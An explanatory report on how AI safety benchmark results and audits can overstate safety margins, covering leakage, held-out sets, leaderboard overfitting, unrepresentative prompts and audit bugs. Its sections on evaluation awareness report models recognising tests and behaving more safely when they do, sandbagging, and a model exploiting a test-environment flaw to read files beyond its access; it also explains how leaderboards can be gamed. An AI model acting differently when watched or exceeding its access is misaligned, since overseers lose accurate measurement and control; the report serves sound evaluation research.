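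The drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B mostly or entirely disappears, and the small drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may disappear too. Qwen3Guard's drop remains. It failed to flag about 10% of the harmful public prompts and 64% to 71% of the new ones. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the difference.

Difficulty might explain the gap between guardrails' results on the public prompts and the new ones. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, in different categories from the public ones, and describes them as harder to detect. The study therefore changed novelty and difficulty at the same time, so a guardrail that had never seen any public benchmark might also have done worse on the new set. Young acknowledges that the choice of prompts may have favoured attacks expected to succeed, and that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

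Differences between the models are weak evidence of tuning in particular models. They all faced the same new prompts, yet some lost more than 30 points on harmful prompts and others lost almost nothing. However, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught so few of the harmful public prompts that its score had little room to fall.

The scoring also makes the Granite result hard to interpret. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and, according to the error analysis, allowed 12.5%. It apparently gave no clear verdict on the remaining 38% or so, and these count as wrong in the accuracy figures. In some cases it had started answering the request instead of classifying it. Sorting such answers differently could change both the score and the gap.

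A small gap is also a poor reason to choose a guardrail, because the held-out score matters more for a safety margin than the drop. A guardrail that labeled prompts by coin flip would score about 50% on both sets and show no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught roughly half of the new harmful prompts, compared with roughly a third for Qwen3Guard, but it was right on only 66% of harmless prompts, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard.

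### Matching new items to old ones

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) matched new items to old ones much more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, to resemble GSM8k, the public maths test that Yang and Chen also used. Leakage makes the safety margin look smaller on a capability test like this one, but the same matching method would work equally well for harmful prompts.

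The writers saw three GSM8k problems as examples and had to produce new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. These numbers followed the estimated distribution in GSM8k. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This and a further quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

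They then tested the match in three ways:

- People saw four GSM8k problems and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.
- Two older models, neither of which could have trained on GSM8k, scored about the same on both sets.

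With this match, the largest drop was about 8 points. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8k.

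A model that shows no gap may still have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data. They think the model was more likely good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones. Similarly, a model that has seen every public prompt in a harm test may also refuse new ones reliably, in which case its margin is real.

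*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that the gap could still come from a kind of difficulty the matching missed, or from models having adapted to GSM8k's style without memorising its problems. It proposes checking whether surface features alone can distinguish the two sets. If they can't do so better than chance, the matching probably worked. An auditor could run this check on harmful prompts before testing any model.

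### A safety benchmark with a hidden half

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, has had a hidden set from the start. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from a pool, each with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Developers can practise on one set, of which a tenth is public and the rest is available on request. MLCommons keeps the other set secret for official grading, and holds further prompts in reserve to replace some of the secret ones and watch for overfitting.

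Drawing prompts at random addresses the main weakness of the guardrail study, and sets of this size are large enough to detect fairly small gaps. If a model's harm rate were 1% on the practice set and 1.35% on the official set, there would be an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the prompts are unrelated to each other.

Some of the prompts are related, however. Suppliers could write variants of a single original, provided that the variants weren't essentially the same. If MLCommons drew prompts individually, variants of one original could end up in both the practice and hidden sets. A developer who trained on the practice set would then have trained on prompts related to the hidden ones, which could lower the harm rates on both sets. The gap between the two rates would be small, even though both would understate the harm rate for new kinds of request. Keeping all variants of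 an original in the same set would avoid this.

Scoring can also differ between the practice and official sets. MLCommons' private scorer combines several AI models, some of which were trained on human-labelled answers to practice prompts, so it may be more accurate on the practice set. The difference is larger for developers who practise on their own, because MLCommons tells them in *Technical Users* to use an openly available scorer such as Llama Guard, while the official test uses the private one. A fair comparison requires running the private scorer on both sets.

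MLCommons could publish such a comparison for every model it grades. Ghosh and colleagues don't report the gap between scores on the public practice set and the hidden prompts, because their paper leaves out all model results and refers readers to a website that MLCommons can update. Without that gap, readers can see how a model did on prompts its developer hadn't seen, but not how much its practice score overstates its safety.

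MLCommons keeps the details of its scorer secret as well. A developer who had a copy could use it to filter the model's answers, blocking every one the scorer would mark as harmful. The model would then get a perfect score but still give the harmful answers that the scorer misses. The rules also forbid tuning a model to refuse whole topics because they appear in the benchmark, and violations can lead to a permanent ban.

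### How a hidden set wears out

A developer can overfit to prompts it has never seen if it keeps getting scores on them. Suppose it makes small random changes to a safeguard, submits each version to the hidden test and keeps the changes that lower the reported harm rate. Some of those changes improve the safeguard in general, but others help only on that set of prompts. After enough rounds, the hidden set has influenced the safeguard and is no longer a held-out test.

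*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see the share they got wrong. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that got more than 50% right, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages on the scored labels, so the combined entry beats 50% on those labels but does no better than chance on any others.

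With *k* submissions scored on *n* items, this attack can produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*). If the attacker had fixed all the submissions before seeing any scores, the error would grow only like √((log *k*)/*n*). Ignoring constants, 100 submissions on 10,000 items give an error of about 10 percentage points with the attack and 2 with submissions fixed in advance.

Honest analysts can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 possible predictors, all of them random noise. The analyst kept predictors that seemed to work on both sets, combined 500 of them and tested the result on the same held-out set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%.

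Frequent reuse of a test set doesn't always cause much damage. Blum and Hardt found little sign of overfitting to the public scores in a Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. But an organiser can't count on that, and both papers propose ways to limit how much developers can learn from each score.

#### The Ladder

The Ladder reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the best so far. For a harm test, it would work like this:

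1. The organiser chooses a step size *η*, such as 0.25 percentage points, and starts with no best score.
2. The developer submits a model, and the organiser measures its harm rate on the hidden set.
3. If that rate is lower than the best score by more than *η*, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η*, reports it and records it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser reports the old best score again.

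A developer who makes a tiny change therefore learns only that it didn't produce a clear improvement. Scores can improve by *η* only about 1/*η* times, so the number of possible histories of feedback is limited. Each history leads to one particular next model, and an ordinary error bound can cover all those models at once. After *t* submissions, the chance that the reported best differs from the true best by more than *ε* + *η* is at most

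exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) × log(4*t*/*η*) + 1)

With a good choice of *η*, the Ladder's error is of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Ignoring constants again, on 10,000 items that is about 11 points for 100 submissions and 12 points for 1,000 submissions. With ordinary feedback, the same increase in submissions would raise the attack's error from 10 points to 32, so the Ladder is most useful when there are many submissions.

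The guarantee covers only the best score, not every model's score. It also assumes the organiser knows who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the required number of items grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls.

These errors are far too large for a 1% limit. By the formula above, guaranteeing an error below half a percentage point for 100 submissions would take more than 300 million prompts. That figure is for the worst case, where scores could fall from 100% to zero. A harm rate that starts at 2% can fall by far fewer steps, but the published guarantee still gives no practical assurance for rare harms.

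Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own step size by comparing the new model with the old one item by item. It suits error rates well above zero. But in a harm test with 520 prompts, it would report a new score for any model that fixed as few as two harmful outputs and added none, so it would hide very little from the developer.

#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues use a different approach, in which the analyst can study a training set freely but can question the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. In a harm test, the public prompts would take the place of the training set. The organiser sets a tolerance *T* and a budget *B* for corrections. Each time the developer asks about a model's harm rate, the algorithm does the following:

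1. If the budget is used up, it stops answering.
2. It compares the model's average on the public set with its average on the held-out set.
3. If the difference is below *T* plus some random noise, it returns the public average.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with a little noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the tolerance.

When the public result holds up, the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden prompts. The noise limits what the developer can learn from the corrections. Adding it is a technique from differential privacy, which was designed to stop published statistics from revealing facts about individuals.

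The method guarantees that, with high probability, all the answers are within a chosen distance of the true values until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of corrections must grow slightly more slowly than the square of that size. Unlike the Ladder, the method gives an answer for every model until it stops.

In the experiment with random predictors, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but it used a tolerance of 4 percentage points. If the limit were 1% and a model had a failure rate of 0.38% on the public set and 1.2% on the hidden set, Thresholdout with that tolerance would normally return 0.38%, confirming the overstated margin. A much smaller tolerance requires a much larger hidden set. For 100 questions, an accuracy of half a percentage point and one correction, the formula in the proof gives a size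 of about 1.1 billion prompts, though Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use.

#### Reporting only a pass

Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and limits how often it can return the more revealing answer. In a simple form that suits safety limits well, the organiser reports only whether a model passed, and testing ends at the first pass. A developer can reach its tenth submission only by failing nine times, so it could have planned that submission before testing began. The organiser can then apply the Bonferroni correction for the number of permitted attempts.

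The table applies this to a hidden set of 3,000 unrelated prompts and a 1% limit.

| Attempts allowed | Most harmful outputs that still pass | Chance that a model with a 0.4% harm rate passes on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 99% |
| 10 | 16 | 90% |
| 100 | 13 | 68% |

Allowing a developer ten attempts weakens the test's protection only slightly. The protection disappears if the organiser also reveals the number of harmful outputs or the prompts that caused them. Developers will understandably want this information to fix the model, and a separate practice set can meet much of that need.

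AILuminate may reveal more about its hidden prompts than this. MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the private scorer to score models on about half of the full benchmark prompt set. If that half includes official prompts, each practice score reveals something about the hidden set. According to a checklist in the 2025 paper, the first version also did not adopt a strict limit on the number of evaluations. Replacing prompts regularly would reduce the damage, and MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a new system for doing so, with quality checks on new prompts and records that others can audit.

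### Private, dated and one-time sets

An organiser can keep one set of test items private and reuse it, publish new items regularly, or write a new set for each test. LiveBench, a general benchmark that adds questions every month, takes the second approach. The choice affects how much the tests cost, how long the items must stay secret and how much outsiders can check.

| Design | Cost | Secrecy | What outsiders can check |
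|---|---|---|---|
| Private set, reused | High at first, then low until the set wears out | Must last for years | Very little until the organiser releases the items |
| Dated new items | Continuous writing and checking | Needed only until the test | The items, their dates and the scoring |
| One-time set | A full set for every test | Needed only until the test | Everything, if the organiser publishes the set afterwards |

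A private test set is hard to keep private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the organiser has to send the prompts there. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with GSM1k because they believed that companies don't usually train on such data. They also kept back a small number of finished problems that they never sent to anyone, so that a later comparison could reveal a leak. Keeping a set private also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty items or checking that the set matches the public one. The researchers did promise to release all of GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

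*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of tests inside cryptographically secure environments, which are meant to keep the questions hidden from the model until the test. This could make private test sets more trustworthy, but an outsider would still have to trust whoever wrote the questions and chose the scorer.

Dated items are easier to check, because anyone can compare an item's date with the end of a model's training. The comparison is only useful if the developer truthfully reports when training ended, counting any later safety training. Difficulty can also change from month to month, so a rise in the harm rate may only mean that the new prompts are harder. Running an unchanged older model on each new batch would show how much of the rise comes from the prompts.

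Test sets that are used only once give the cleanest evidence, since no earlier score could have influenced the model, but writing 3,000 good prompts for every test is expensive. Software can generate new items cheaply from templates. Zhang and colleagues note that such items often differ only in their numbers and cover a tiny part of the range of problems. Items from the same template also resemble each other, which lowers the effective sample size.

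For a release decision, a one-time test set seems worth the effort, with a public practice set for everyday development. The organiser can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts before the test and the prompts themselves afterwards, so anyone can confirm that they weren't changed in between. The prompts can then be added to the practice set. A model may still detect that new prompts are part of a test, which is a separate problem from leakage.

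## What audits miss and how they go wrong

New or secret prompts can expose luck, selection and leakage, but they don't help if the audit has the same gaps as the original test. Kaur gives three conditions for using a test to predict behaviour in deployment. The sample must be large enough, the prompts must represent what users will send, and good results must carry over to prompts outside the test. Repeating a test with more prompts of the same kind mainly helps with sample size.

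### A second test from the same wrong population

Suppose all 520 of the developer's prompts are plain requests, but 30% of harmful requests from real users are disguised. The model's harm rate is 0.3% on plain requests and 4% on disguised ones, so its rate in real use is 0.7 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 4%, or 1.41%. An auditor who draws 3,000 fresh prompts by the developer's procedure gets only plain requests and finds about 9 harmful outputs. The exact upper bound is 0.52%, so the auditor confirms the margin, although the model's rate in real use is 0.41 percentage points over the 1% limit.

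More generally, suppose requests of type *j* have a harm rate of *θ*ⱼ and make up a share *v*ⱼ of the test and *w*ⱼ of real requests. The test then understates the harm rate by

Σ (*w*ⱼ − *v*ⱼ) × *θ*ⱼ

The number of prompts doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger audit only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. In the extreme case Kaur describes, all failures come from a kind of request that is very rare in the test and very common in deployment. A clean result then puts no upper bound on the harm rate users would see.

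Kaur measured how much AdvBench and HarmBench differ from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She scored similarity by shared words and by a neural network's representation of each sentence. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by the neural method. The averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were only 0.057 and 0.055.

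She concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts, so passing both doesn't show how a model would behave in ordinary use. Her other measurements fit less well with the word "redundant", because the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (a statistical distance of 0.014 to 0.022) as either was from the real queries.

Kaur also cautions that ordinary chats are not attack traffic. A benchmark of harmful requests should differ from everyday questions, and it may closely resemble what real attackers send. Nobody can check this without a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and she considers creating one a higher priority than building bigger benchmarks. Her comparison also doesn't show whether the estimated margin is too high or too low. Most everyday questions are harmless, so the harm rate over all traffic could be far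 below the benchmark's rate, while the rate for determined attackers could be far above it.

### Testing a different product from the one people use

Even with the right prompts, an audit can test a different product from the one the public uses. Developers and auditors usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets software send it prompts directly. Most people use a chat website, which may add its own instructions, filters and web search.

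In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website and through the API. They used 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. On both the website and the API, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off, for 4,812 responses in all. The table converts the model's SafetyBench accuracy to error rates and applies a hypothetical limit of 15%.

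| How the model was used | Wrong answers on SafetyBench | Margin under a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| API, no search | 11.5% | +3.5 points |
| Website, no search | 14.1% | +0.9 points |
| Website, with search | 15.6% | −0.6 points |
| API, with search | 19.4% | −4.4 points |

An auditor who repeated the test through the API without search would keep confirming the widest margin. Of these differences, the effect of search has the strongest evidence. The gap between the website and the API without search was significant on SafetyBench only before correction for multiple comparisons, and it narrowly missed significance on BBQ.

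The API and the website also disagreed more than chance variation between runs would explain. On SafetyBench without search, answers to the same question differed 4.3% of the time between two API runs, 8.2% between two website runs, and 10.3% between an API run and a website run. On BBQ, up to 21% of questions got inconsistent answers across three runs under the same conditions.

This test covered one product for one week, without logging in, and measured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions rather than harmful outputs. The chat product can also be safer than the API. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved the handling of harmful requests. A test without those instructions would understate the margin for people who use the website.

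### Models that recognise a test

Even an audit with realistic requests on the right product can give a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which it does so. If its harm rate is *θ*ₐ in those runs and *θ*ᵤ in the others, the test will on average measure

*aθ*ₐ + (1 − *a*)*θ*ᵤ

Let *a* be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, *θ*ₐ its harm rate in those runs, and *θ*ᵤ its harm rate otherwise. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its true harm rate is *θ*ᵤ, and the audit overstates the safety margin by *a*(*θ*ᵤ − *θ*ₐ). Suppose the model recognises 60% of test runs and has a harm rate of 0.2% in those and 1.2% otherwise. An audit of 3,000 prompts would then find about 18 harmful outputs, a rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 1.2%, and the auditor would confirm a margin that doesn't exist.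 Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its questions.

On a test of dangerous skills, a model might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. This also overstates the margin.

Running several different tests helps less if the model recognises all of them. Kaur points out that the results then all depend on one decision by the model about how to behave, which limits how much they can reveal together. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising every test and behaving well throughout. A completely clean set of results is then at least a fifth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so no number of clean tests can cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of five.

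#### How often models recognise tests

RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes the clearest comparison with real use. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable English. On 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, the translations included a belief that a test was under way, compared with under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats. This is a second-hand report about a programming benchmark, and the translations may be imperfect.

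Other measurements count only what the model writes. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's remarks about being tested are significantly more frequent than those of earlier models. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control robots, checked the models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks for suspicions of being tested. It found them in 19% of episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those where the model kept acting and seeing the results. Most of these suspicions came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to judge how often they suspected a test.

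If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but the company's model card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Anthropic takes this ability as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

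Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail and other crimes, because it distrusted them. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that the model often said it was being tested. Since this was common and the scenarios were variants of only three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also noticed the test in runs where it didn't mention it.

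#### How much recognition changes the result

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the whole difference, the unsafe rate from a test that the model always recognised would have to be multiplied by about 1.6. In the running case, that would raise 0.38% to about 0.6%, which is still under the limit. However, *SayDo* used robot tasks, which are a poor guide to chat requests.

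The model's suspicion that it was being tested may not have caused the difference, because an obviously staged danger could both make a scenario look like a test and make the instruction easy to refuse. *SayDo* found no sign that awareness of being tested systematically influenced outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test where refusing might be correct, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

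The strongest evidence that recognising a test matters little comes from experiments that changed what a model wrote about being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared answers with and without such remarks, and also inserted remarks into the models' reasoning. They found only a limited effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

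That result applies only to what models write, and they may act on things they don't mention. The same paper cites an experiment in which training a model on invented documents about how evaluations work improved its safety scores, even though the model never mentioned being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which directly altering models' internal activity changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

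Anthropic tried a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, but had limited effects elsewhere (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic offered the innocent explanation that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. The method also had little effect on awareness that the model didn't express, so the experiment may have missed part of the effect.

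*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card, reports a similar increase in cooperation with misuse for the later Claude Mythos Preview. The altered model still misbehaved less often than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the change affected the size of the margin but not the conclusion that Mythos Preview was an improvement.

Auditors can't use these results to correct the harm rate by a fixed amount, partly because evaluation awareness takes several forms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured it in six ways and found that the scores were barely correlated. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect on behaviour depends on what the model suspects, and that a model is more likely to comply when it thinks the test is about its capabilities. Such a model could give more harmful outputs in a test than in real use, which would make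 the safety margin look too small. Auditors can still report how often awareness appears and whether the model passes when the runs showing it are excluded.

### Bugs in the audit itself

Auditors write software too, and its faults can be invisible in the published numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the failures in their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks. They tested two open models on 200 items from each benchmark and made three kinds of edit, to an item's format, its wording or its meaning. A good benchmark's score should usually change when the meaning does and stay stable otherwise. They summarised this as

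ratio = change from meaning edits / max(change from format edits, change from wording edits, 0.01)

A ratio well above 1 looks like a sign of a good benchmark. They found five kinds of failure.

An audit can go wrong when its edits never reach the model. One format edit was supposed to change the labels on multiple-choice answers. The old program for building prompts applied it, but the new scorer had its own prompt builder and ignored it. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, 100% of these edits had no effect, but a check on the old program put the figure at only 0.2% and 1.8%, respectively. The bug made the benchmarks look insensitive to format and inflated the ratio. Comparing the original and edited prompts as the scorer used them revealed the bug.

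A text-matching program found an answer in only 44% of one model's responses to TruthfulQA and counted the other 56% as wrong. If a format edit changed the style of the responses, it also changed how many the program could parse, so part of the edit's apparent effect on the model came from the change in parsing. Counting the parsed responses exposes this fault. The researchers instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option.

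**Some scoring didn't follow the benchmark's rules.** CrowS-Pairs compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, and the scoring program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. One model's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always chose the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the program listed all the correct options first, and a model scored 1.000. It scored 0.485 after the researchers switched to another version of the test and shuffled the options.

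They introduced the third scoring error themselves while fixing the label bug. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, the new scorer looked only at the 50 most likely next tokens. On most items neither possible label was among them, so the scorer used a default answer. The measured effect of format and wording edits dropped to exactly zero, while the effect of meaning edits was 0.2. The formula above then gives a misleadingly high ratio of 20. They found the error only by inspecting the raw probabilities, and the corrected ratios were about 8 and 11.

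To give valid error bars, a bootstrap has to draw each edited item together with its original. An early version drew them separately and gave a confidence interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. That result came from a third model that the researchers later dropped, and they have no direct comparison with the corrected method, so their evidence is weakest on this point.

One audit measure didn't suit the BBQ benchmark, where a fair model should give the same answer when an edit swaps one social group for another. One model's answers didn't change at all, so its ratio was zero. Under the formula, that suggests a broken benchmark, but a perfectly fair model could produce the same result. The model scored 0.34 with three options per question, so it may also have been close to guessing. Fixing the code can't show which explanation is right.

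After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. None could have reached the study's highest grade of evidence, because two of the six required checks were only proposals. The study used two small models, 200 items per benchmark and one prompt template, so it shows that such bugs can happen and produce believable numbers, but not how common they are in other audits. Li and colleagues started from a registered plan, but they treat the work as exploratory because they found some of the failures later.

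Similar bugs could easily lead an audit to confirm a safety margin that doesn't exist. If an auditor rewrites the developer's prompts but the software keeps sending the originals, the model will appear to refuse the new wording reliably. Before an audit, the auditor can run a few known harmful outputs through the whole system and check that the final count includes them. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a record of every bug, including the wrong number it produced, how they found it and how much fixing it changed the result.

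### False alarms

An audit can also wrongly conclude that a margin was overstated. For example, if a model's true harm rate is 0.4%, a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would put the measured rate over a 1% limit. Testing a different version of the product can have the same effect. If a developer reported SafetyBench results from the API and an auditor tested the website, both without search, the auditor would find 2.6 percentage points more wrong answers even if the developer had made no mistake.

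Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor compares the developer's harm rate with a newly measured one in each of 20 unrelated categories, using a 5% significance level and no correction for multiple comparisons, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is up to 64% even when the true rates are identical.

A suspicious result needs a second look because the model may be able to solve the problem without a leaked answer. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, where some of its answers have leaked. In a correction to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that an improved check flagged 11 answers in a multi-agent test as possible unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of the 11.

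The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points from three lost answers. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. For the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, so that correction may have been too large. If a test measures a dangerous skill, marking genuine successes wrong would make the safety margin look wider than it is.

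A developer accused of overstating its margin will naturally recheck only the outputs the auditor labeled harmful, so both parties should agree in advance on a blind recheck that also covers those labeled harmless. The auditor also has to save the outputs and exact prompts, or nobody can tell a false alarm from a real failure.

### Who controls the audit

Agreements about rechecking are useful only to the extent that the auditor is free to report the result. An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the test items, who pays, what access the auditor has and who can block publication. Arrangements differ in their strengths, and auditors who are close to the developer often have better access but are less independent.

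Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Testing a version without that training can reveal skills that refusals would hide. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the risk from automated AI research remained low. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in its system card.

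Encarnación and colleagues needed no special access, because anyone could use the website and buy access to the API. They chose their own random sample from the two benchmarks and published their data. But they couldn't see the model's internal activity or find out which part of the product caused the differences. Comparing test awareness on SWE-bench Verified with test awareness in real conversations required both the model's internals and private user data, which outsiders can get only from the developer.

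Some reviewers assess a model's documentation without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent the cards are and how far outsiders can verify them. Such a review can find missing sample sizes or vague methods, but it can't detect that a reported harm rate is wrong. Similarly, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say in *EvalSafetyGap* that a system card is good evidence of the procedure a developer says it followed, but not independent evidence that its model is safer than others.

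An auditor who depends on a developer for future paid work has a reason to avoid a verdict the developer won't like. Kaur thinks better statistical methods cannot remove this conflict of interest. She wants independent evaluators to run their own tests and to judge whether a test was large, varied and realistic enough to support the developer's claim.

Who decides whether an audit is published can matter as much as the audit's quality. Suppose a model's true harm rate is exactly 1% and a developer commissions five separate audits of 3,000 prompts each. Each audit has about a 3% chance of confirming the margin by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 16%. A developer that can choose which audits to publish could then release only the favourable ones. This is the winner's curse again, with selection among audits instead of model variants. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post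 on GPT-5.6 Sol would have allowed that kind of selection.

Government bodies can avoid some of these conflicts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated frontier models with both public and private benchmarks, some developed with universities and federal agencies, according to Encarnación and colleagues. Private benchmarks allow held-out testing. CAISI also published draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Kaur compares the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations with METR's and Anthropic's own commitments, and finds that all three deal more directly with whether safety carries over to new kinds of attack than with sample size or how well the prompts represent real use.

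Legal duties are less specific than any of these audits. Li and colleagues compare Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, with the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654. All three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular academic benchmark. Documentation is useful to an auditor, but a developer could carefully document a single run on 520 public prompts without anyone repeating the test on new or held-out prompts.
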